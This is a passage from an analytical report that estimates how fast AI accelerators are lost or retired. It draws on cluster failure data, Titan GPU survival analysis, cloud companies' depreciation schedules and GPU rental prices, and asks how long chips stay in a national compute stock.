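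Delta's replacement rates of 0.4% a year for A100s and 0.8% for H100s are far below the rates from training logs, but they are based on only six replaced GPUs. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in such small counts, run from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also used less than those of a company training a large model, which are busy almost continuously. Its A100s were busy about half the time, and its H100s 20% of the time in an early measurement. The rates also exclude the testing period before normal operation, when many defective chips would show up. A stock estimate should include those early losses unless the maker replaced the chips under warranty.

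### Servers, TPUs and Ascend chips

Most of the detailed evidence is about NVIDIA's GPUs in American clusters. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by Huawei engineers, quotes an often-repeated IBM figure that 2–5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. Over a year, that is 24 to 60 failures per 100 servers. If each server had eight GPUs and every failure were in a GPU, the rate would be 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 GPUs a year. The actual GPU rate should be lower, since some of the failures will have been in other parts.

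Li and colleagues also quote a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs. That would be 108 failures a year per 100 GPUs, more than ten times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The gap is another sign that these figures depend heavily on what engineers call a failure.

The paper says that monitoring software for Huawei's own Ascend chips sorts faults into six levels of severity, from harmless ones that need no action to critical ones that lead it to isolate the chip completely. The paper's recovery method allows for a failed chip that never rejoins the cluster, although the chip remains in its server and therefore in the stock. The severity scale can't be turned into an annual rate, so an analyst estimating China's losses has to borrow rates from NVIDIA hardware. The assumption that those rates apply to Ascend chips is weak, because Ascend chips are designed and manufactured differently.

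Evidence on Google's TPUs is also limited. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Meta's Llama 3 run, which used H100s, had six interruptions from the same cause in 54 days, or one every nine days. These rates can't be used to compare the reliability of the two chips without the number of TPUs in use. Google's estimate also doesn't include how many of the affected TPUs it retired.

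### From interruptions to lost chips

The table puts the main figures on the same scale. Only the two Delta rows count GPUs that staff replaced.

| Study | Chips | Period | Events counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, on BLOOM | 384 GPUs | Average over the run | GPU failures | 14–27 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | GPU-related interruptions | 6–11 |
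| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | About ten weeks | Interruptions from GPU faults | 3.3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 GPUs | Estimate | All failures | 29 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 55 days | GPU failures with an error code | 13 |
| IBM, quoted by Li and colleagues | Servers, assumed to hold eight GPUs | Monthly rate | Hardware failures of any kind | 3–7.5 |
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | 895 days | GPUs replaced | 0.4 |
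| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | 146 days | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |

A reasonable range for permanent loss is 0.3% to 3% of chips a year, with about 1% as a middle value. This is a calculation from the studies above, not a published measurement.

The lower end is slightly below Delta's replacement rate for A100s, to allow for replaced GPUs that the maker repairs and sends to another customer. The upper end is based on the 3.3 GPU faults per 100 GPUs in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, on the assumption that nearly every fault permanently disabled a different chip. That assumption is pessimistic, since many memory faults clear. But the 3.3 figure excludes GPUs that failed outside the job and any GPU faults listed under PCIe devices, so lowering the upper end would be hard to defend.

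The middle value combines three parts of the evidence:

- Meta's job had 2.4 memory interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. On Delta, one in 12 uncorrectable memory errors on H100s led to a replacement. If the same proportion holds, memory faults remove 0.2 GPUs.
- GPU computing faults add 0.8, on the assumption that every one is permanent and affects a different GPU.
- Silent data corruption and other numerical errors add 0.1, counting one bad GPU in each of the seven servers that Meta identified.

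The total is 1.1 GPUs per 100 a year. The weakest step is the one-in-12 proportion, which is based on only two replacements. If half of the memory interruptions led to a permanent loss, the total would be 2.1, still within the range.

At the rates in this range, a stock of a million accelerators would lose 3,000 to 30,000 chips a year. At the Llama 3 rate for all GPU faults, it would lose about 110,000.

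The range assumes that owners can get faulty GPUs repaired or replaced. A state cut off from the maker by export controls would lose some chips that other owners get back, so its rate would probably be in the upper part of the range. The loss could exceed 3% if owners discarded whole boards. With eight GPUs per board and one permanent fault per 100 GPUs a year, scrapping every affected board would remove about 8% of the stock annually, though an owner short of accelerators would have a strong reason to salvage the working chips.

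The range also applies only to fairly young chips. Delta's A100 records cover less than two and a half years, and its H100 records cover less than five months. Using 1% for a chip's seventh or eighth year assumes that wear-out hasn't begun by then, and none of these clusters ran long enough to test that.

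## How long have whole fleets of accelerators stayed in service?

The best long record of ageing accelerators comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed over 100,000 GPU-years of data from its six productive years, compared with about 1,300 GPU-years in the Delta study. The public record for their data gives the total as 100,000 hours, but that must be a mistake, because Titan's GPUs together would have passed that total in their first six hours.

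Titan needed three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. According to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*, the machine completed only 92–93% of its work in an early 14-day series of stress tests, short of the required 95%.

The circuit-board fault took years to appear. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan at first had about one failure a week, although its operators had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, after three and a half years of operation, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day.

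By late 2016 Oak Ridge, NVIDIA and Cray, which built Titan, had traced the failures to a manufacturing defect in resistors on the card that carries the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself. The resistors were hard to repair, so Oak Ridge had to replace whole cards, but NVIDIA had stopped making the K20X by then. Oak Ridge eventually got enough replacements, some of them newly made, to swap 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, about half of Titan's total.

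Titan shut down in August 2019 after about seven years of service (HPCwire, *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer*, 2019). More than 30,000 GPUs passed through its 18,688 positions, and dividing the 100,000 GPU-years among them gives an average of between three and four years each. An analyst who knew only the machine's size and closing date would miss more than 11,000 of the GPUs Oak Ridge acquired and overestimate how long the rest lasted.

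### Chips that leave before they fail

Many of the GPUs that Oak Ridge removed from Titan still worked, and others were still running when the machine closed. Statisticians call such cases "censored" because the final lifespans are unknown, although each GPU lasted at least as long as its time in service. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, takes these minimum lifespans into account.

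Take five chips in a six-year study:

| Chip | What happened | Age at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | 2 years |
| B | Owner removed it in working order | 3 years |
| C | Failed | 4 years |
| D | Still running when the study ended | 6 years |
| E | Still running when the study ended | 6 years |

The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, updates the survival rate at each failure and counts only the chips still under observation. One of the five chips fails at two years, so the survival rate falls to 80%. Chip B drops out at three years, which doesn't change the rate but leaves three chips under observation. One of those three fails at four years, so the rate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%, and stays there until the end.

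Cruder methods give different estimates. Counting B as a failure gives a six-year survival rate of 40%, leaving it out gives 50%, and assuming it would have lasted all six years gives 60%.

The method works only if the removed chips were no more likely to fail than the ones left in place, and on Titan they were more likely to fail. NVIDIA chose which GPUs to replace based on their age, past failures and heat exposure, and its predictions were over 90% accurate at the peak of the trouble. Survival estimates for Titan are therefore probably somewhat too high. Comparing GPUs in the same position removes part of the bias, because position largely determined heat, but it doesn't correct for NVIDIA choosing cards that had failed before.

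### Survival by position in the cabinet

Titan's 200 cabinets each held three stacked cages of GPUs. According to Data Center Knowledge, cool air entered at the bottom and rose, so the top cage received air that the two below had already warmed.

In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke read survival rates for GPUs in the bottom cage off a chart by Ostrouchov and colleagues. Over 95% of these GPUs survived three years. Over 90% of those in the two better node positions survived six years, as did over 60% of those in the worse positions.

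Goedecke chose the bottom cage to exclude badly cooled GPUs, but two-thirds of Titan's GPUs were in the other cages. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) models all 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the server. Both kinds of failure were signs of the failing resistors.

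The model gives each type of failure a Weibull curve, in which the share of GPUs that have escaped it by age t is:

share surviving = exp(−(t / L)^k)

L is the age by which 63% have failed, and k sets how closely failures bunch around that age. For lost connections, k is about 5, which indicates wear-out. L is 6.7 years in the best node position of the top cage and 13 years in the same position of the bottom cage. For memory errors, the model splits the GPUs into two groups. About 59% have failures bunched closely around L, which is 4.5 years in that top-cage position, and the rest hardly ever fail from memory errors.

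Multiplying the survival rates for the two types of failure gives the share of GPUs still working. The table shows this share for a typical cabinet and slot, based on the published estimates.

| Cage | Node position | Working at three years | Working at six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Best | Almost 100% | 93% |
| Bottom | Worst | 99% | 68% |
| Middle | Best | 99% | 54% |
| Middle | Worst | 95% | 23% |
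| Top | Best | 96% | 25% |
| Top | Worst | 81% | 4% |

The figures for the bottom cage agree with Goedecke's reading of the chart. The average of the six rows is about 95% at three years and 45% at six, so the whole fleet did much worse in its later years than its best-cooled part. The six-year figures for the middle and top cages are the least certain. Oak Ridge replaced many of the hottest GPUs well before six years, so these figures depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

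Min and colleagues attribute most of the difference between cages to temperature. They also found shorter lives in the rows of cabinets near a wall, where heat may have escaped less easily. The explanation is less clear for node positions, because Goedecke reports that nodes lower in the cage lasted longer, while Min and colleagues report that higher nodes did, even though the air there should have been warmer.

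These differences come from heat acting on a defective part, so they don't show how much a warm position would shorten the life of a card without the defect.

Two other figures from the Titan data are easy to mistake for survival rates. Only 22% of the original GPUs have a recorded failure, but many of the other 78% were removed in mid-life. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) gives a censoring rate of 94.16%. That rate matches the share of GPUs that never lost their connection, so it appears to exclude memory errors, which were nearly three times as common as lost connections.

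### One machine, several MTBFs

The failure counts that Zimmer and colleagues report for different periods give very different MTBFs for the same model of GPU.

| GPUs | Failures | MTBF per GPU | Failures per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, before mid-2015 | 1 a week | 358 years | 0.3 |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 4.3 years | 23 |
| 9,188 old GPUs, after the replacements | 5 a day | 5 years | 20 |
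| 9,500 new GPUs, after the replacements | 1 a day | 26 years | 4 |

The last two rows use round numbers from a simplified example in the paper, so they are only approximate.

Over Titan's whole life, its GPUs had an MTBF of about 24 years, based on 100,000 GPU-years of operation and 4,220 failures among the original GPUs. The replacements had only a few failures. The MTBF of 2.9 years per GPU that people also quote can't be an average over Titan's whole life, because that would require about 34,000 failures. At a constant failure rate, it would also mean that only 36% of the GPUs survived three years, whereas 95% did.

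The lower figure could describe the worst months or the hottest positions, or it could include repeated errors on the same card. The survival figure covers the first three years in the best-cooled cage, before most of the defective cards failed, so both figures can be correct.

A low failure rate in a chip's first years may not last, as Titan's GPUs showed. In mid-2015, after two and a half years of data, Titan's operators had recorded a rate of 0.3 failures per 100 GPUs a year, which is the bottom of the range supported by evidence from A100s and H100s. About a year later the rate was more than 80 times higher. Published cluster data on H100s cover only their first years, so these chips could have a similar defect that has not yet shown up.

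A defect like this might also do more harm in a country under export controls. NVIDIA helped Oak Ridge find the cause and choose which cards to replace, but the lab still struggled to get enough cards of a discontinued model.

### Summit, Google's TPUs and Amazon's A100s

Oak Ridge's next large machine, Summit, had 27,648 NVIDIA V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no evidence that the laboratory had to buy a second set. That rules out mass failure, but not steady losses. If 3% of the GPUs had failed permanently each year, Oak Ridge would have needed about 5,000 replacements over six years, and could have drawn them from spares and warranty returns without a purchase large enough for outsiders to notice.

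Most public evidence about commercial fleets comes from what companies choose to disclose. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization", according to Goedecke. If so, some TPUs can physically last eight years and still do work that Google considers worth their electricity and space. The statement doesn't include how many TPUs of that generation Google installed, and even if half of them had failed, the rest could still be fully used.

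In February 2026 the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, claimed that it had never retired an A100 server. The oldest A100s were then less than six years old. This is stronger evidence than Google's because it covers every server of one type, including any that failed early. But it doesn't show how many GPUs were replaced inside those servers. If 1% of A100s failed permanently each year and AWS replaced each one, a third of its eight-GPU servers would need at least one new GPU over five years, even though AWS hadn't retired any servers. Goedecke also raises the possibility that AWS has a stock of unused A100s to use as replacements.

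Both companies rent out their chips and spread the cost of the chips over several years, so they benefit if people believe the chips last. Goedecke argues that executives seldom lie outright about concrete technical facts, which is a fair reason to accept both statements as literally true, but neither statement includes a failure rate.

Goedecke also cites an anonymous comment on the forum Hacker News about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year at a constant rate. The figure is plausible but impossible to check.

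### The claim that GPUs last three years at most

Critics of AI spending now commonly argue that accelerators have a much shorter lifespan. The claim comes from an October 2024 post by Tech Fund, an anonymous account run by a technology investor. Tech Fund quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google's parent, Alphabet, who thought that a heavily used GPU would last one to two years, or three at most. The claim spread after Shilov reported it for the technology site Tom's Hardware in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Shilov wrote that the site couldn't verify the architect's name and so couldn't fully trust the claim.

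Goedecke thought the quotation probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots around that time and credited some of them to Tegus. If the quotation did come from Tegus, the architect probably did hold the job described, but was being paid to sound well informed. The architect gave no failure count, and it isn't clear whether "lifespan" meant physical life or service life.

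Shilov considered the claim plausible because modern GPUs use 700 watts or more, and Titan's GPUs did use much less. Titan normally drew 5 to 6 megawatts, according to The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer*. That is about 270 to 320 watts per node, which covers a GPU, an ordinary processor and everything else. A single H100 can use more than twice as much. Titan's GPUs were also in use only about half the time, and they had ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, which causes many of the faults in newer chips. Higher power doesn't necessarily mean a hotter chip, because newer data centres also have stronger cooling, but Titan's record doesn't rule out a shorter life for an H100.

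The failure data that Shilov cites in support of a three-year limit are evidence against it. From the GPU and memory faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, he calculates a failure rate of 9% a year, or about 27% over three years. Even if every fault had destroyed a GPU, nearly three-quarters of the GPUs would still be working after three years, by which time the architect expected all of them to have failed.

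Titan is a harsher test in one respect, because its cards had a defect that heat made worse. Even so, about 80% of the GPUs in its hottest positions lasted three years. The A100s at AWS are also hard to explain if heavy use makes GPUs fail within three years, unless AWS has quietly replaced most of them.

Three years is almost certainly too short an estimate of the typical data-centre GPU's physical life. It is a more accurate estimate of how long the most demanding AI developers want to use a chip for their largest training runs.

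### How long a chip model stays in front-line training

Epoch AI measured this period for each accelerator model from when it went on sale to when a developer published the last known leading AI model trained on it. An AI model counted as leading if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published.

The five accelerator models in the analysis that were at least as new as the V100 had a median of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older models had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI considers the older models less relevant because developers had not yet settled on a few types of chip for large-scale training.

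The figures have two opposing biases. AI developers usually publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes each period look slightly longer than it was. Epoch AI also left out any accelerator that had been used to train a leading model in the previous seven months, because developers might still train leading models on it. Like dropping chip B from the five-chip example, this tends to make the median too short.

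Time since release measures the age of a design, and individual chips can be much younger. NVIDIA made A100s from 2020 to 2024. If the A100 left front-line training 3.9 years after its release, a chip from the first batch would have done that work for almost four years, and one from the last batch for almost no time.

Both chips would still have been in the stock at that point. AWS was still running its A100 servers in early 2026, and customers could easily rent A100s for AI work. An analyst who removed every accelerator from a national count after four years, because leading developers had moved on, would be removing chips that still work and earn money. The four-year figure is useful for the narrower question of how many of a state's chips its developers would choose for training their largest models.

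## Why do company accounts say five or six years when critics say three?

Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. Some investors argue that the accelerators inside lose their economic value in two or three, which would mean that the companies are overstating their profits. A chip can keep working beyond both its accounting life and its economic life, but people estimating a national chip stock may be tempted to use either figure as a lifespan because data on how long chips physically last are so scarce.

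### One chip on two schedules

A company pays for an accelerator upfront but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. It usually uses straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal amount in each year of the chip's accounting life. A $30,000 chip reduces profit by $10,000 a year on a three-year schedule and by $5,000 a year on a six-year one. Suppose the chip earns $12,000 a year after electricity and upkeep, and runs for six years.

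| | Three-year schedule | Six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in each of years 1–3 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Profit in each of years 4–6 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Total profit | $42,000 | $42,000 |

The longer schedule shifts reported profit to earlier years without changing the total. If the owner scraps the chip after three years, $15,000 of its cost is still on the books under the six-year schedule, and the owner has to expense all of it at once.

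*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a planned resale narrows the gap between the schedules, because companies depreciate only the part of the cost that they don't expect to recover. An owner who plans to sell the $30,000 chip for $12,000 after three years records $6,000 of depreciation a year, only $1,000 more than an owner who plans to keep it for six years and then get nothing for it.

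### Who chooses the number

A company's managers choose the accounting life, and its auditor must agree to it. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) quotes a guide by the accounting firm PwC, under which the estimate reflects how the company intends to use the asset and may differ from the asset's economic or physical life. Two companies with identical chips can therefore choose different lives within the rules.

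Managers can revise a chip's estimated life when they have new evidence or a new replacement plan. The revision changes only future charges. After two years on a six-year schedule, the $30,000 chip has $20,000 of its cost left to charge. If the company then cuts the total life to four years, it charges $10,000 in each of the remaining two.

A write-down is a different step, for equipment that won't earn back its remaining book value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes the American rules, under which a company compares book value with the cash it expects from using the equipment and then disposing of it. Halfway through a six-year schedule, the $30,000 chip has a book value of $15,000. If its owner expects $4,000 a year for three more years and $1,000 from a sale, the total is $13,000, and the owner must write the chip down to its market value. At $5,000 a year, the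 total would be $16,000 and no write-down would be required. Companies usually run this test on groups of assets, so strong earnings from new chips can hide weak earnings from old ones.

Companies also record a charge when they retire equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early, according to Cooper, around the time it shortened some of its accounting lives. Unlike a change in accounting lives, such a charge is evidence of real retirements, but it is in dollars and doesn't show how many accelerators left service.

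### Six companies since 2020

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the latest annual reports of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and the GPU rental company CoreWeave. The table adds Oracle and the earlier changes.

| Company | Changes to the accounting life of servers | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some equipment (2025) | 5 to 6 years |
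| Microsoft | 3 to 4 years (mid-2020), 4 to 6 (mid-2022) | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 years (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) | Generally 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years in use by 2023, most raised to 5.5 (2025) | 5 to 5.5 years |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years (mid-2022), 5 to 6 (mid-2024) | 6 years |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years (2023) | 6 years |

theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* also has Microsoft and Alphabet at six years from 2023, but it misses their earlier move from three years to four. Two smaller GPU clouds use shorter lives, five years at Lambda and four at Nebius. Among the five companies that Sean compares, the changes at Amazon and Meta in January 2025 are the most recent.

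Those two changes took effect on the same day and went in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the useful life of some equipment from six years back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta expected its own change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon's earlier extensions had saved it more than the reversal cost, with savings of $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

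The schedules are weak evidence about accelerators because they cover servers and networking equipment as a group, with no separate line for GPUs. American accounting rules, unlike international ones, also don't require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Usvyatsky thinks that companies probably chose the extensions of 2022 to 2024 for whole server fleets, many of them full of ordinary processors, and that they then applied the same lives to GPUs, which made up a growing share of the fleets. In her view, the fair criticism is that they didn't revisit the number as the mix changed.

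### Burry's $176 billion and Brightman's H100

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, made the dispute famous in November 2025. He argued that this equipment has a real economic life of two to three years, and that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

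His estimate of about $59 billion a year is plausible if his premise is right. Halving a six-year life doubles the annual charge, so an understatement of that size would require about $350 billion of equipment. At the end of 2025, Amazon (2026) alone had servers and networking equipment that had cost $172 billion. The accusation of fraud is much weaker. Usvyatsky explains that under American rules, a revised estimate is an error only if the original was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Cooper adds that companies have some reason to be realistic, since overestimating the equipment's life leads to higher charges or visible losses later.

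Burry's premise depends on how quickly new chips arrive. NVIDIA now releases a new design roughly every year, and each does more computing per watt. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes a report by Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, that quantifies the effect. By Brightman's figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34%. He concludes that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although it can run for much longer.

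An H100 that makes a loss by Brightman's measure may still be worth running. He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. His percentages imply that he divided profit by about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth. Those amounts are close to the book value, after two and four years, of a $40,000 chip depreciated by about $6,700 a year over six years. If his $4,400 loss includes that depreciation, the H100 was still earning at least $2,300 more than it cost to run, and the owner would lose money by switching it off.

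Brightman's argument about power is harder to answer. Large cloud companies can't get as much electricity as they want, so they have a reason to replace a working chip with one that does more computing per watt. He estimates that about a third of their spending expands capacity and most of the rest replaces what they already have.

### Lighter work for older chips

NVIDIA replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they have seen them stay in use that long, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years ago were still running at full utilisation. NVIDIA has a financial interest in these claims, since it would sell fewer chips if buyers expected them to last only three years. Neither statement includes a count of retired GPUs.

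CoreWeave's evidence is its contracts. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in late 2025 that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. In August 2026 he announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. This is good evidence that a customer expects to have a use for A100s in 2029, but it doesn't show how old those chips will be. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes the contract as income nine years after deployment, but it counts from the A100's launch in 2020, and a chip made in 2024 would be only five when the contract ends.

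*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises three reasons why Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, thought critics' fears were overstated. Better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand for inference is growing, and a company can often do that work with a larger number of older chips. And China, which has fewer and weaker chips than the United States, will buy whatever it can get.

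The second reason matters most for service life. In theCUBE Research's model, a GPU typically spends one or two years training large models, then two answering users' requests, then two on work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. This pattern is modelled rather than measured, but it explains how Brightman and CoreWeave can both be right about the same chip, which may stop earning its highest rates after three years but still bring in revenue.

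### What old chips rent for

Rental prices are a better test than either side's statements, because renters are spending their own money. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the price of an H100 from its 2023 peak. The last row comes from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
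| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term (spot) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term (spot) |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term (spot) |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

Advertised prices are higher, with a median of $3.53 in mid-October. The types of price aren't strictly comparable, but the rent has clearly fallen by about two-thirds since 2023 and recovered somewhat since late 2025. Intrator also claims that older chips now rent for as much as they did years ago or more. That may be true of CoreWeave's own contracts, but not of H100s in general since 2023.

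Zeoli assumes that an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, that customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time), and that it costs $0.40 an hour to run. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, it earns about $14,300 a year after running costs. An H100 bought in late 2023 is now in its fourth year. Brightman's figures show a loss in that year, but on Zeoli's assumptions the chip makes a profit of about $7,700 after $6,700 of depreciation (spreading its cost over six years) and before the cost of capital. Zeoli's running cost may be too low, because he uses the same $0.40 for the A100, which needs less power. At $0.70 an hour, the H100 would still earn about $12,500 a year before depreciation.

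On the same assumptions, an H100 has to rent for $1.49 an hour to cover depreciation over six years and $2.57 to cover it over three. The contract price in October 2025, just before Burry spoke out, was $1.70, enough for six years but not for three. By October 2026 the rent was high enough for either. Burry's case therefore looked much stronger when he made it than it does now, and it would look stronger again if rents returned to their 2025 level.

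Amazon first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. It costs roughly $0.40 an hour to run, so even the lowest rent is about two and a half times the running cost. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March. The number on offer grew by 13% over the same months, so the number rented grew by about 37%. Ornn sells data on computing prices, and its figures cover only chips listed for short-term rent, not A100s that owners use themselves or have put in storage.

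Some of this strength comes from a shortage of new chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, attributes a 22% rise in H100 rents within a month to companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips. If supply caught up, rents for old chips would probably fall. But the lowest A100 rent would have to fall about 60%, and H100 rents about 85% from October's level, before the chips were no longer worth running.

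The accounts also have a flaw that has little to do with the length of the schedule. They charge the same amount each year, although the chips earn less as they age. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought in 2023 will earn about $101,000 above its running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. A straight-line charge equals 21% of the first year's earnings and 56% of the sixth year's. American accounting rules would let companies keep the six-year life and charge more in the early years. Lenders are already more cautious than the companies, since loans secured on GPUs usually run for three to five years.

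### When to switch off an old chip

An owner deciding whether to keep a chip running can ignore its book value. The purchase price is gone whatever the owner does. If the building has spare power and space, the rule is simple:

keep the chip running while income per hour > electricity and upkeep per hour

An A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run earns $0.62 an hour after running costs. About $0.36 of the running cost is for data centre space. If that space would otherwise sit empty, switching the chip off would save the owner little more than the $0.05 of electricity, so the owner would keep it running at even lower rents.

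If the building has no spare power, the old chip is also in the way of a new one. It then has to earn more per watt than the new chip would after paying for itself:

keep the old chip while (old income − old running cost) ÷ old watts > (new income − new running cost − purchase cost) ÷ new watts

Purchase cost here means the new chip's price, with interest, spread over the hours it will work. Running costs depend mostly on power, so they are similar per watt on both sides and nearly cancel out, which leaves rent per watt. The table uses each chip's maximum rated power and its September 2026 rent. The rents for the three newer chips are all Ornn prices from the same day.

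| Chip | Rated power | Rent per hour | Rent per hour for each kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 watts | $1.02–1.58 | $2.55–3.95 |
| H100 | 700 watts | $3.28 | $4.69 |
| H200 | 700 watts | $4.56 | $6.51 |
| B200 | 1,000 watts | $6.75 | $6.75 |

Suppose a new B200 costs $60,000 including its share of the server, works 6,132 hours a year for six years, and has a 10% annual cost of capital. The purchase then costs about $2.12 an hour, which leaves $4.63 of the rent. An A100 earns less than that per kilowatt, so its owner should replace it. An H100 earns almost the same, at $4.69, and an H200 is clearly worth keeping.

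The H100's result depends on prices that change quickly. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour. At that price, an H100 would have to rent for about $5.20 to keep its slot. The result also depends on the B200's own lifespan. If a B200 had to pay for itself in three years, as the critics think it should, the purchase would cost about $3.75 an hour and leave $3.00 of the September rent. The H100 would then easily keep its slot, and so would the A100s that rent for more. Owners would therefore have more reason to keep old chips running if new ones had a short economic life.

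The rule also holds only if the owner can get a B200 and has somewhere to put it. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. An older air-cooled hall may suit A100s and little else, which would help to explain why so many are still in use even though they compare poorly with B200s per watt.

A data hall with one megawatt of power for its chips can run 2,500 A100s or 1,000 B200s. If a cloud company replaces all the A100s in such a hall with B200s, the number of chips running falls by 1,500, but the company holds 3,500 chips until it sells or destroys the A100s.

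### A state with no new chips to buy

An owner who can't buy a B200 at any price has no better use for the 400 watts saved by switching off an A100. The first rule then applies instead of the second, even if electricity is short, and the owner keeps the chip on while its work is worth more than its electricity and upkeep. If there isn't enough power for every chip, the owner stores the least efficient ones, which remain part of the stock.

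Most real cases lie between the two. China can buy its own Ascend chips and has obtained some of NVIDIA's, so a Chinese owner compares an old A100 with the chips it can get. Suppose the best of these earns $3 an hour per kilowatt after paying for itself. The owner should then keep an A100 that rents for $1.58 an hour, while an American company that can buy B200s should replace the same chip.

Chinese prices fit this reasoning. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) lists A100s and H100s among the mainstream products in China's rental market, alongside the Ascend 910B. James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reports that prices of five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled by June 2026. Buyers wouldn't pay that much for equipment they expected to switch off soon.

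A state may also keep chips running at a loss because it values computing for reasons that rental prices don't reflect, such as military research. An analyst who applies the five or six years used in American company accounts to such a state will probably remove chips from the count too early. The critics' two or three years would be further off, because that estimate depends on owners being able to buy better chips every year.

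### Working chips with no book value

Even in American data centres, chips outlast their depreciation schedules. According to Zeoli, cloud companies stopped renting out NVIDIA's K80 about seven years after its launch, Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine. None was withdrawn because the chips had stopped working. NVIDIA had also dropped the V100's generation from its current software in August 2025. Owners can keep using the older software, but over time it will run fewer new programs.

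Amazon's $172 billion for servers and networking is the original cost, and it includes equipment like this, which Amazon has fully depreciated but still holds. An analyst who divided a company's net book value by the price of a chip would miss these assets.

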